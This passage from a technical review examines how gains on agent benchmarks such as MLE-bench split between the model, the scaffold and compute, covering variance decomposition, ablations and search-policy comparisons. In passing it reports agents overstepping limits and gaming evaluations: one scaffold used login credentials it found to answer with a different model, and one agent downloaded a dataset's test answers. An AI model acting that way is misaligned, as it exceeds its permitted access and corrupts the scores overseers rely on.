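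The interaction is −3.2 percentile points, so on this scale extra workers add less when the model is better, but on a log-odds scale there is no interaction. The quantity g is the odds, P / (100 − P). According to the formula, the newer model multiplies the odds by 1.67 with any number of workers, and going from one worker to eight multiplies them by 2.09 with either model, so the two gains add up in log-odds. The gains shrink in percentile points only because the scores are getting closer to 100. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use log-odds for this reason in their analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' scores and costs. Percentile points are easier to interpret as places on a leaderboard, so neither scale is the only right one, but a claim about interaction means little unless the scale is specified.

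The formula could not have shown an interaction in log-odds, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave both models the same β. They had set aside the eight-worker results for Gemini 3.1 as a test, and one and two workers are too close together to determine β. So they assumed that β is a property of the architecture, meaning how the workers divide tasks and share results, kept the value from Gemini 3.0, and fitted only α and γ. The resulting formula predicted the eight-worker results with a typical error of 3.6 percentile points.

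This is decent evidence that β carries over, but the test covered only two versions of one model family on one set of contests. The error is slightly larger than the interaction of 3.2 points, so we can't tell from these data whether the newer model gains less from extra workers. The formula is less accurate early in a run. After three hours it gives about 62 for Gemini 3.1 with eight workers, while the measured score was 71.7. It is usable for dividing the gain at 24 hours, but would badly understate the model's part at three hours.

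### Computing inside the scaffold's share

Eight workers running for 24 hours use 192 GPU-hours, while one worker uses 24. The 14.8 points credited to the scaffold therefore partly reflect an eightfold increase in computing, and the scaffold's share would be much smaller with equal GPU-hours. With Gemini 3.0, eight workers scored 59.9 after three hours and one worker scored 56.8 after 24 hours. Both used 24 GPU-hours, so running workers in parallel added 3.1 points by itself. Running the eight workers for the full 24 hours added another 11.9.

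That split also depends on the order in which the changes are made. The advantage of eight workers over one at equal GPU-hours grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. Someone who increased the computing first and then divided it among eight workers would therefore credit the arrangement with much more than 3.1 points. A fuller analysis would treat model, scaffold and computing as three separate changes, which requires eight combinations instead of four.

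The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget of C GPU-hours:

N = √(γC / β)

For 192 GPU-hours, this works out to about ten workers for Gemini 3.0 and four for Gemini 3.1, which makes most of its progress in the first few hours. A scaffold tuned for one model may therefore put another at a disadvantage. The disadvantage here is tiny, because the formula predicts that each model would gain less than half a point over the eight-worker version.

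### Variance in larger grids

With many models and scaffolds there is no single "old" and "new" pair to compare, so researchers ask instead how much of the variation in scores goes with each. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Their formulas apply to any complete grid. They write the average score of model m under scaffold h in run s as

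y = μ + a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h) + e(m, h, s)

Here μ is the average score over the whole grid. The model effect a(m) is that model's average score minus μ, and the scaffold effect b(h) is that scaffold's average score minus μ. The interaction c(m, h) is the pair's average score minus μ, a(m) and b(h). The last term, e, is the difference between one run's score and the average for its pair.

To get from effects to shares, Wang and colleagues square each effect and add up the squares over every run in the grid. If there are M models, H scaffolds and S runs per pair, the sums are

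- model: SS(model) = H × S × Σ a(m)²
- scaffold: SS(scaffold) = M × S × Σ b(h)²
- interaction: SS(interaction) = S × Σ c(m, h)²
- runs: SS(runs) = Σ e(m, h, s)²

When every model is run with every scaffold the same number of times, the four sums add up to the total squared variation, so dividing each by the total gives its percentage share.

These percentages are shares of variance, which can differ from shares of a gain. For the AIRA2 grid above, the formulas attribute 32% of the variance to the model, 67% to the workers and 1% to the interaction, while the Shapley shares of the gain were 41% for the model and 59% for the workers. The workers' effect is 1.4 times as large as the model's, and because variance depends on the square of each effect, the workers account for about twice as much of it. Saying that the scaffold "explains two thirds" of the variation would therefore overstate its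 part in the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues use a related comparison. **Harness variance** (HV) is how much scores vary across scaffolds for one model, averaged over the models. **Model variance** (MV) is how much they vary across models under one scaffold, averaged over the scaffolds. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a complete grid with R runs in total,

HV = [SS(scaffold) + SS(interaction)] / R

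MV = [SS(model) + SS(interaction)] / R

HV and MV both include the interaction, so their ratio depends on it, but which one is larger depends only on the main effects.

The split between model and scaffold can change with the choice of models. Averaged over four groups of tasks in *MedicalHarness*, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. On the tasks that involve finding a fact in a long patient history, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance (HV/MV) was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with the three that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results. Dropping two models therefore made the scaffold look more important than the model, even though the tasks and scaffolds were the same.

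Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 7.8 on software bugs. But they picked three models for being close together on a public leaderboard, which kept MV small. They also built three scaffolds ranging from a bare loop to one with checks and rollback, which helped make HV large. The choice of scaffolds also affects the spread in machine learning engineering. GPT-4o's medal rates span 7.9 points across Chan and colleagues' three scaffolds, but only 4.3 if MLAB is left out.

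A variance share therefore describes only the models and scaffolds in the grid. To generalise to others, a researcher has to treat those in the grid as a random sample from a larger population and use a statistical model designed for that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a standard definition of the population of scaffolds, or a standard way to decide that models are comparable without relying on leaderboards whose scores also reflect the scaffolds used.

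Dividing a gain takes a different method when some combinations of model and scaffold are untested. In the leaderboard data that Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed, most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so an easy benchmark could make a scaffold look better than it was. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of the run, then checked how much adding either the model or the scaffold improved the prediction. The scaffold improved it more. They also added the two one after the other and got similar results in either order, because models and scaffolds explained mostly different parts of the variation in scores. The results could still depend on the choice of sample, and the researchers point out that many are relative to the general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline.

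### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the **compute-equivalent gain**, which is how much more computing a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement without the scaffold or other enhancement.

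1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computing at which a model without the enhancement would reach the higher score.
4. The gain is C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results. In one of these, GPT-3.5 with LATS, a scaffold that searches a tree of possible programs, did better on a set of short Python problems than GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computing to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computing. However, LATS used about 80 times as much computing per problem, because its tree went up to eight levels deep, with five candidates at each level and two model calls per candidate.

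In tests of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, repeated sampling made up for an even larger difference in training compute. A small model with a million samples per problem beat a model that had taken about 100 times as much compute to train but had only 1,000 samples per problem.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from 2023 and earlier, and they were rough even then. On another benchmark, Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain from LATS was equivalent to using about 400 times as much training compute, but they did so by extending a line through two points. GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 with ten times the training compute, and LATS scored 39 points above an older agent, which gives 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. The training compute figures for both GPT models were also estimates by outsiders.

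The unit also has two deeper problems. If extra training hardly improves the score on a benchmark, even a small gain from a scaffold will correspond to an enormous amount of training. Many scaffolds also let a model do things it can't do without one. A language model with no tools can't train a predictor or submit a file on MLE-bench, however much computing went into training it, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead, though they found little data for this in 2023.

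Separate gains can't simply be multiplied. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested improvements to the training of small language models. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain. The gain also depended on the target. An older design needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern one to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. These were changes to training, not scaffolds, but there is no obvious reason why multiplying gains should work better for scaffolds.

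For AIRA2, the gain from a newer model is more practical to measure in workers than in training compute. According to the formula, Gemini 3.0 needs about four workers to match Gemini 3.1 with one worker when both run for 24 hours.

### What an attribution claim must report

A reader can check a claim that a gain came from the model or the scaffold only if the researchers report the following.

- The exact model version, with evidence that the scaffold really used it. Wang and colleagues traced each scaffold's network connections beforehand, and excluded one that had found login credentials on the machine and was answering with a different model.
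- The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works out before it acts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tests of one set of weights under three scaffolds at several settings. Higher settings always produced longer output, but pass@1 rose unevenly, with plateaus and dips along the way. A comparison at only one setting could therefore favour one scaffold by accident.
- The scaffold's code and version, including any changed defaults. One of Wang and colleagues' scaffolds stopped showing the model its tools after about 11 rounds of tool use, until they raised the limit to 200. Zhang and colleagues propose a standard "Harness Card" that covers the running environment, tools, context, scheduling, logging, checks and permissions.
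- The budget in hours, GPUs, tokens and money, and which of these were equal across the cells. As the AIRA2 example shows, most of a "scaffold" gain can be extra computing.
- The number of repeated runs, or seeds, and the spread of their results. On *MedicalHarness* tasks where success was rare, differences between runs made up 40% of the variance, slightly more than the model did.
- The selector that chose the final answer, and the data it used. AIRA2 guides its search with one hidden tenth of the labelled data and picks the winner with another. Even so, its selection gap after 24 hours was about four percentile points, which is larger than the interaction in the worked example.
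- A simple baseline with the same budget, such as independent attempts with the same selector.
- The separate result for every pair of model and scaffold, along with any pairs of models that change places when the scaffold changes. With the individual scores, readers can apply whichever convention they prefer, but they can't recover the scores from an average, a ratio or a Shapley share.

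## Ablations within one model

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model stays the same, any difference in the score comes from the scaffold, the compute or chance. Several research groups have run such experiments on machine learning tasks. Two studies measured the effects of the reliability of the scores that guide an agent and of the rule for choosing which program to work on next, and in both studies reliability mattered more.

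### Operators and search policy in AIRA-dojo

Toledo and colleagues built AIRA-dojo, a test environment that lets researchers swap an agent's operators and search policy independently. Most of their runs used the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite, with 24 hours and one GPU per run.

They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. This policy starts at the root of the tree of programs and at each fork moves to the program v with the highest value of

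Q(v) + c · √(log N(u) / (N(v) + ε))

Q(v) is the average validation score of v and its descendants, N(v) is the number of times the search has visited v, N(u) is the same count for v's parent u, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second term favours programs that the search has rarely visited, and c sets its weight. With c = 0, the policy chooses the program with the highest Q(v).

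Toledo and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 for c, and the medal rate hardly changed. An evolutionary policy did no better. It keeps a fixed number of programs, chooses parents with probability proportional to their scores, and replaces the weakest programs with the offspring. Removing AIDE's summary of earlier attempts also made almost no difference.

They then rewrote the operators to prompt the model for simple solutions at first and more elaborate ones after several attempts at the same point in the tree. When the model drafts or improves a program, it sees only the other attempts at that point, which should keep its ideas varied. When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of earlier fixes, so that it doesn't keep undoing and redoing the same change. The operators also prompt it to reason for longer.

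With greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing greedy search with tree search added less than two points more, bringing the rate to about 47%. Toledo and colleagues call the interplay between operators and policy critical, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the operators alone. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AIRA-dojo, later wrote that the advantage of advanced policies over greedy search in that study was not statistically significant. Which policy ranked higher also depended on the measure, since with R1, greedy search won slightly more gold medals than tree search.

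The results also depended on running time. In a 90-hour version with ten runs per contest, AIDE levelled off early, while both agents with the new operators improved for longer. Tree search began to decline after about 50 hours. Greedy search peaked later, at about 53%, and then declined too.

Validation scores kept rising while the true results fell, so the agents were increasingly choosing programs that did well only in validation. Toledo and colleagues found that using the hidden test scores to choose the final program from each finished search would have raised medal rates by 9 to 11.6 points according to their detailed results, or 9 to 13 according to their summary. Either increase is several times the gain from tree search. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best result achieved much of this increase.

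They also ran searches that used the test scores from start to finish. The medal rate rose by 9.4 points for tree search and 12.4 for evolution, but by 15 for greedy search with the same operators. Adding these gains to the actual medal rates would put greedy search at about 60% and tree search at about 56%, so greedy search might well have been the better policy with a perfect evaluation signal. A broader search may therefore help partly because it protects against misleading scores.

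### AIRA2 with one part removed

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2 to overcome the limits found in the AIRA-dojo experiments, then removed its parts one at a time. Every version below used Gemini 3.0 Pro and ran three times on each MLE-bench-30 contest. The first three numeric columns show percentile ranks.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Medal rate at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
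| Complete system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% |
| Single-turn operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 52.2% |
| Independent sampling instead of evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 45.9% |
| No fixed hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5% |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 41.1% |

**Evolution.** AIRA2 keeps its finished programs in a shared population. Whenever a worker becomes free, the software picks a parent program and asks the worker to improve it. In 15% of cases, it picks two parents and asks for a combination. In a population of N programs, the chance of picking the one ranked r, with 1 the best, is proportional to

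(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

where T is 0.2. With ten programs, the best has a 45% chance, the second 27% and the third 15%. The policy therefore favours the leaders strongly but sometimes returns to weaker programs.

In the version without evolution, the eight workers started from scratch each time. After three hours, this version was 13 points ahead of evolution on one GPU. But it gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours and finished at 65.2, barely above the 63.5 that evolution reached on one GPU with an eighth of the GPU-hours.

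Independent sampling levels off because a new attempt can't benefit from the earlier ones. If all attempts have the same distribution of scores, the tenth has a 10% chance of being the best so far and the hundredth has a 1% chance. Evolution avoids this by starting later attempts from better programs, and its lead over independent sampling grew from 5.2 points at 3 hours to 7.8 at 24 hours and 10.8 at 72 hours.

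In a contest to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms, AIRA2 tried training a fairly good neural network to predict the atoms' electric charges as well, which lowered the score. The next worker read the logs and saw that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the network was still improving. It trained a larger network for longer and reached bronze. AIRA2 then borrowed a data-preparation method from a much weaker program and eventually reached gold. A worker starting from scratch would not have had those logs or that second program, but one success doesn't show how often access to earlier attempts matters.

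**The hidden evaluation.** AIRA2 splits the labelled data once and uses the same split for every program. Separate software scores each program on data whose answers the agents can't see. Without this protection, agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores, as in AIDE. That version was 15.0 points behind the full system after 24 hours and 19.7 points behind after 72, and the gap grew because it stopped improving. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

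Self-reported scores can be badly wrong. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, an agent's code stored the correct answers as words but set up the scoring function for numbers. The function returned an error of zero, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that selected programs by this score would have kept this one as its best for the rest of the run.

Toledo and colleagues had attributed the decline in long runs to overfitting, meaning that the search fits its programs to accidents of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by choosing the final program with the same data that had guided the search. Overfitting should have made the chosen programs worse on the test data over time, but they kept improving, and choosing with fresh data was only marginally better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to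 noise. When each program uses its own validation data, some get an easy split or a faulty score, and the search builds on them.

This is good evidence that the agents weren't memorising the validation data. But noise and overfitting partly overlap as explanations. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one, and the effect of luck grows with the number of candidates. Many statisticians would call that overfitting too. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also expect that true overfitting could appear with more compute.

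An agent can find the answers elsewhere even when the evaluation data is hidden. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded results on 11, but a manual audit found problems with five of those results. In one, the agent downloaded the original data set, which included the test answers, and looked them up.

Single-turn operators, which get one reply per step, had nearly caught up with the standard ones by 72 hours, with a medal rate of 60.0% compared with 61.1%. This is probably because the outer loop passes logs and error messages to later calls. The standard operators had only Python and a command line, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect a larger gap on tasks that require browsing or other tools.

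Going from one GPU to four added 14.4 points at 24 hours, and going from four to eight added only 0.6. Most of the 15-point gap between one GPU and eight came from the difference in total computing, since the gap was 3.1 points when both had used 24 GPU-hours.

### Baselines without a selection rule

AIRA2's results suggest that evolution is valuable, but Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that much simpler methods often do as well as elaborate search. They tested two baselines. In independent sampling, the model writes every program from the same prompt. In **sequential conditioned sampling**, the model writes a batch of programs, then repeatedly receives a random few of those that ran successfully and writes a new batch. The software uses the scores only to choose the final winner. In the mathematics experiments, however, the prompt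 included the scores, so the model could still learn from the better examples.

Gideoni and colleagues compared both baselines with AIDE on ten MLE-bench contests, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, one GPU and 24 hours per contest. The baselines used AIDE's prompts without its memory. Programs written in a single attempt almost never ran without errors, so they also let the baselines debug each program until it worked.

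| Result on ten contests | AIDE | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Silver or gold | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| At or above the human median | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| At least as good as AIDE | – | 2 | 6 |

Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six of ten contests, which is weak evidence that it is the better method. If the two were equally good, sequential sampling would still win six or more about 38% of the time. Two of its six wins were also tiny, such as an accuracy of 0.9623 against 0.9620. The result does make it unlikely that AIDE's selection rule and memory give it a large advantage on these contests. Independent sampling clearly did worse than AIDE, so the test doesn't support ignoring earlier programs altogether.

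Gideoni and colleagues also found that the prompt and the search space mattered more than the search algorithm, but this finding comes from mathematics problems, not machine learning contests. One problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii have the largest possible sum. ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, found the best known packing in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, and in one of three with a plain prompt. Both baseline methods did worse with ShinkaEvolve's hinted prompt than with the plain one.

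The search space is the set of solutions that a program can express. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same bound, 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand to allow a larger class of functions, and all three methods improved to 0.3482. Rewriting the problem improved the bound more than changing the algorithm did. In Kaggle contests, the closest equivalents to the search space may be the available software and data, but Gideoni and colleagues did not test these.

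Another of their experiments shows how noisy evaluation can make one search method look better than another. Search systems designed scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions, and each system kept the scaffold with the best validation score. Independent sampling seemed to have found a better scaffold than ShinkaEvolve after three evaluations per question, but there was no clear difference after ten, and all the winning scaffolds scored lower on the validation questions than they had at first. Retesting the most promising 20% of scaffolds before choosing one led to a choice that also performed well on new questions.

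### When broad search pays

Unlike MLE-bench contests, which start from nothing, much research starts from code that already works. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 tasks that start from working code, such as improving a published method for detecting unusual images or for training a network without revealing private data. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had three runs per task, with 100 experiments per run. The agents saw only validation results. After each run, the benchmark software took the version with the best validation result and scored it on separate test data.

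The score is the improvement over the original code's result, divided by the distance between the worst and best possible results. For example, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% scores 0.10. Results worse than the original score zero.

| Agent | Search policy | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of past experiments | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keeps a change only if the validation score rises | 0.192 |
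| AIDE | Improves the best program, with some repairs of failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution in several linked populations | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Works through a list of separate ideas | 0.132 |
| AIRA-dojo's agent | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

The simplest policy almost tied with the most complex one, and the tree search that had done best in Toledo and colleagues' experiments shared last place. Using the same editor for every agent makes the comparison fairer, but Zou and colleagues had to remove the agents' own editors and some supporting parts. They acknowledge that the agents may do better in their original form.

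Zou and colleagues explain the near-tie by how often small changes help. When improvements are common, or "dense", a greedy agent finds one after another, while a broader search uses experiments to try uncertain alternatives. When improvements are rare, the greedy agent gets stuck because it rejects every change that doesn't help immediately, while a broader search can keep several unpromising directions open until one works.

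They divided the tasks into nine dense and nine sparse ones. According to the published scores for each task, Autoresearch averaged 0.349 on the dense tasks and AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.318. On the sparse tasks, AI Scientist v2 led with 0.067 to Autoresearch's 0.035. But one sparse task, on recognising digits with misleading colours, accounts for about 60% of the gap on sparse tasks, and its results varied widely between runs. The division is also based on how often the same agents found improvements, so it is better at explaining these results than at predicting new ones.

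To test the idea, Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch. It starts greedy and, after a certain number of experiments without improvement, branches from several of its best earlier versions. It averaged 0.208, slightly ahead of the other six agents. This supports the explanation only modestly, because the team designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing results on the same 18 tasks.

They also checked whether the way an agent searched correlated with its final score. Agents that improved early tended to score higher, though this is partly true by definition, since an agent that improves early and keeps the gain tends to finish well. The final score had almost no correlation with the number of types of solution an agent tried (0.01) or with the number of tokens it used. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, had instead found that agents with more varied ideas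 did better. In the new study, successful searches also moved further from the original code and in fewer directions, but these correlations are weak (0.12 and 0.14 in size), and with twelve measures tested, either could easily be due to chance.

### Why evolution seems to help only in AIRA2

The evidence that an agent should build on earlier programs is fairly consistent, but there is much less evidence that it needs a sophisticated rule for choosing which one to build on. Independent sampling, in which workers never see an earlier program, lost in both studies that included it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found in AIRA2 that it trailed evolution by 7.8 points, and in Gideoni and colleagues' test it matched or beat AIDE on only two of ten contests. Sequential sampling and Autoresearch both build on earlier programs, and they did well. AIRA2's gain from evolution is therefore largely compatible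 with the good results of simple baselines and greedy search.

| Study | Tasks | Budget per run | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | 22 contests | 24 GPU-hours | Tree search and greedy search | Tree search ahead by under 2 points in medal rate |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 30 contests | 192 GPU-hours | Evolution and independent sampling | Evolution ahead by 7.8 percentile points |
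| Gideoni and colleagues | 10 contests | 24 GPU-hours | AIDE and sequential sampling | Sequential sampling better on 6 of 10 |
| Zou and colleagues | 18 research tasks | 100 experiments | Tree search and greedy search | 0.193 and 0.192 |

Budget explains part of the remaining difference. AIRA2 uses eight GPUs, so it reaches the 24 GPU-hour budget of the other two contest studies in three hours. At that point evolution was 5.2 points ahead of independent sampling, but each score had a standard error of 3.6, so even AIRA2 gives no clear evidence that evolution does better at that budget. The lead doubled only after 576 GPU-hours.

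Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, also found that the best policy changes with the budget. They ran Qwen3-Coder-480B with each of four search policies on 12 tasks that involve making software faster, with 500 tests per run. Beam search, which repeatedly extends a limited set of the best programs, often led early, while tree search and evolution often caught up or overtook it later. Evolution did best on tasks where new programs often crashed, because its population preserved working alternatives.

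Yang and Cao averaged the best score so far over all 500 tests, which rewards early progress. Beam search had the highest average of the four policies, 0.718 on a scale where 1 is the best score any run achieved on the task. Choosing the best of the four policies for each task, which requires knowing the results in advance, would have given 0.784. So there is fairly little to gain from choosing among these policies, at least with this model. A fifth policy, which moved its budget towards searches that were still improving, averaged 0.780, close to the 0.784 from choosing the best policy for each task.

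Parallel work also makes a population more useful. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day on contests that need heavy computing, which leaves any selection rule little to choose from. Eight workers produce roughly eight times as many programs, and several can develop the same parent in different ways at once. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zou and colleagues' agents ran 100 experiments and the greedy one still did about as well as the others.

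Cleaner validation scores help every search policy that uses them, but there is no good evidence yet that they help complex policies most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspect that noisy scores hid the benefits of advanced policies in AIRA-dojo, which is plausible because a policy can't favour good programs if the scores don't identify them. But when AIRA-dojo runs used test scores instead, which removed this noise, greedy search improved more than tree search. Greedy search also did well in FML-bench, where all agents used the same validation procedure.

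The samples are small. If the runs are independent, evolution's lead in AIRA2 is about 1.6 standard errors at 24 hours and 2.2 at 72. These figures probably understate the evidence for that lead, because much of the standard error comes from differences between contests. AIRA2's average rank ranged from the 5th percentile on one contest to the 100th on others. Both versions faced the same contests, so comparing them contest by contest would remove most of that variation. More runs would help most with Gideoni and colleagues' ten contests.

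### What removing one part at a time can't show

In AIRA2's table, removing the agentic operators lowers the score by 3.2 points, removing evolution by 7.8, and removing the hidden evaluation or seven GPUs by 15.0 each. These losses total 41.0 points, so a system without any of the four would score 30.8 if the effects simply added up. The table has no result for such a system, and the parts may well interact, so the losses can't be treated as shares of AIRA2's success.

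If evolution makes up for weak operators, the operators would matter more in a system without evolution. Evolution may also be worth little without a reliable score to guide it. AIRA2's table has three of the four combinations needed to check this second possibility: 71.8 with both evolution and hidden evaluation, 64.0 without evolution, and 56.8 without hidden evaluation. If a version with neither scored 49.0, the two effects would add up, while a score of 56.8 would mean that evolution adds nothing unless the evaluation is reliable.

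The size of a loss also depends on what replaces the removed part. The 7.8-point loss came from replacing evolution with starting from scratch each time, so it measures the value of inheritance and selection together. Greedy search would probably have been a stronger substitute. Removing the hidden evaluation also changed who calculates the score, whether every program is evaluated on the same data, and whether agents can see the answers. The experiment does not show whether one of these changes alone would have caused the loss.

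An ablated system may also perform worse than one designed without the removed part, because its designers tuned the remaining parts for the full version. AIRA2 dropped 15 points to 56.8 when it ran on one GPU instead of eight, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues list other agents that scored higher with Gemini 3.0 Pro, one GPU and 24 hours. The tree-search agent from *MARS* (2026) reached 60.4, and FM-Agent 2.0 reached 69.6, only 2.2 points below AIRA2 with eight GPUs. These agents could train on all the labelled data, while AIRA2 held back a fifth for evaluation, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, most of AIRA2's drop seems to come from a scaffold built for several GPUs rather than from a limit on what the model can do with one.

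## Experiments that vary both model and scaffold

An ablation on Gemini 3.0 Pro or DeepSeek R1 measures how much part of a scaffold helps that model, but another model might gain more from the same part, or nothing. Testing this requires a crossed design, in which every model runs under every scaffold. Such experiments are rare in machine learning engineering, probably because each pair of model and scaffold needs its own expensive run on MLE-bench. Most of the evidence comes from programming and general assistant tasks.

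### Two Gemini models under MARS and AIRA-dojo

MARS is a tree-search agent from Google Cloud AI Research. It penalises programs that take long to run, splits its code into several files and keeps a list of lessons from earlier attempts. *MARS* includes a controlled comparison in which its developers ran MARS and AIRA-dojo's agent with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Every pair had three runs on all 75 MLE-bench contests, with 24 hours and one GPU per contest. The medal rates fill a complete two-by-two grid:

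| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% | 13.4 |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% | 12.9 |
| Gain from MARS | 18.7 | 18.2 | |

Changing both the model and the scaffold adds 31.6 points, of which the model accounts for about 13 (42%) and the scaffold for about 18 (58%). The order of the changes hardly affects this split, because the interaction is only −0.5 points. However, the standard errors of the four scores, between 1.2 and 2.5 points, imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for the interaction, so the two gains could still overlap or reinforce each other by several points.

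These shares apply only to this pair of scaffolds. MARS's developers also ran AIDE, which won medals in 23.1% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. If the grid had compared AIDE with AIRA-dojo instead, the total gain would have been 14.7 points, and the model's share would have been 77%. Both calculations use the same Gemini models, but AIRA-dojo improves on AIDE much less than MARS improves on AIRA-dojo.

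MARS's lead is too large to be noise, but its developers ran the competing agents themselves, on a smaller GPU than AIRA-dojo's developers had used. MARS also cost more, at $60.50 per contest versus $39.00 for AIRA-dojo, but the extra spending does not explain the lead. A four-hour version of MARS cost $9.60 per contest and won medals in 28.4% of attempts, more than AIRA-dojo won in 24 hours with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

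### Variety of ideas across six models

Both the model and the scaffold may affect scores by changing how varied an agent's approaches are. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, which took 264,000 GPU-hours. The runs used six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama Maverick, with AIRA-dojo's greedy and tree-search agents.

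Each agent begins with up to five drafts. The researchers noted which kind of predictor each draft planned to train, such as decision trees or a particular type of neural network, and measured variety by the entropy of these choices:

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of drafts that use kind i. H is 0 if every draft uses the same kind and 2 if the drafts are spread evenly over four kinds.

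The variety of ideas differed between models, and between scaffolds running the same model. OpenAI's o3 and its two open-weight gpt-oss models proposed 3.5 different kinds of predictor on average in their first five ideas, while Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM proposed 2.8. With o3 on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite, two kinds of predictor made up 70% of AIDE's drafts, while the four most common kinds made up 68% of the drafts from AIRA-dojo's greedy agent. The model and scaffold may also interact. In the 2025 version of *FML-bench*, the AI Scientist agent explored about as widely as AIDE when both used GPT-5, but more widely when both used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

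Runs with more varied ideas tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. This is weak evidence that varied ideas cause the wins, because the runs form two clusters, one from three strong models with varied ideas and one from three weaker models with less varied ideas. The strong models may win more medals simply because they write better code.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore reduced the variety of ideas directly. In both AIRA-dojo agents, with DeepSeek R1 as the model, they replaced the prompts that encourage different ideas with prompts that ask for similar ones. The share of contests in which an agent's five drafts covered at most two kinds of predictor rose from 40% to 70%. On MLE-bench Lite, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with greedy search and from 47.0% to 38.6% with tree search.

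About half of that fall came from two contests, both on text normalisation. There the agents with similar ideas kept trying to train the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 as well, but they had other ideas to try. The effect in the other 20 contests was therefore fairly small. Variety seems to help largely by giving the agent alternatives when it can't carry out an idea. A model that programs better might need less variety, but the intervention used only DeepSeek R1, so we can't tell from it whether the benefit depends on the model. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suspect that in future variety will matter more for exploring possible solutions than for avoiding failed ones.

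### A gap of up to 28 points on GAIA

The other crossed experiments cover broader agent tasks, which usually require one answer or one code change rather than a day spent improving a score. GAIA is a set of 466 general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the hypotheses and design, then ran five models under three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each.

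One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model takes three roles, dividing up the task, carrying out the parts, and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

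| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) | Level 2, counting runs with the API error as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
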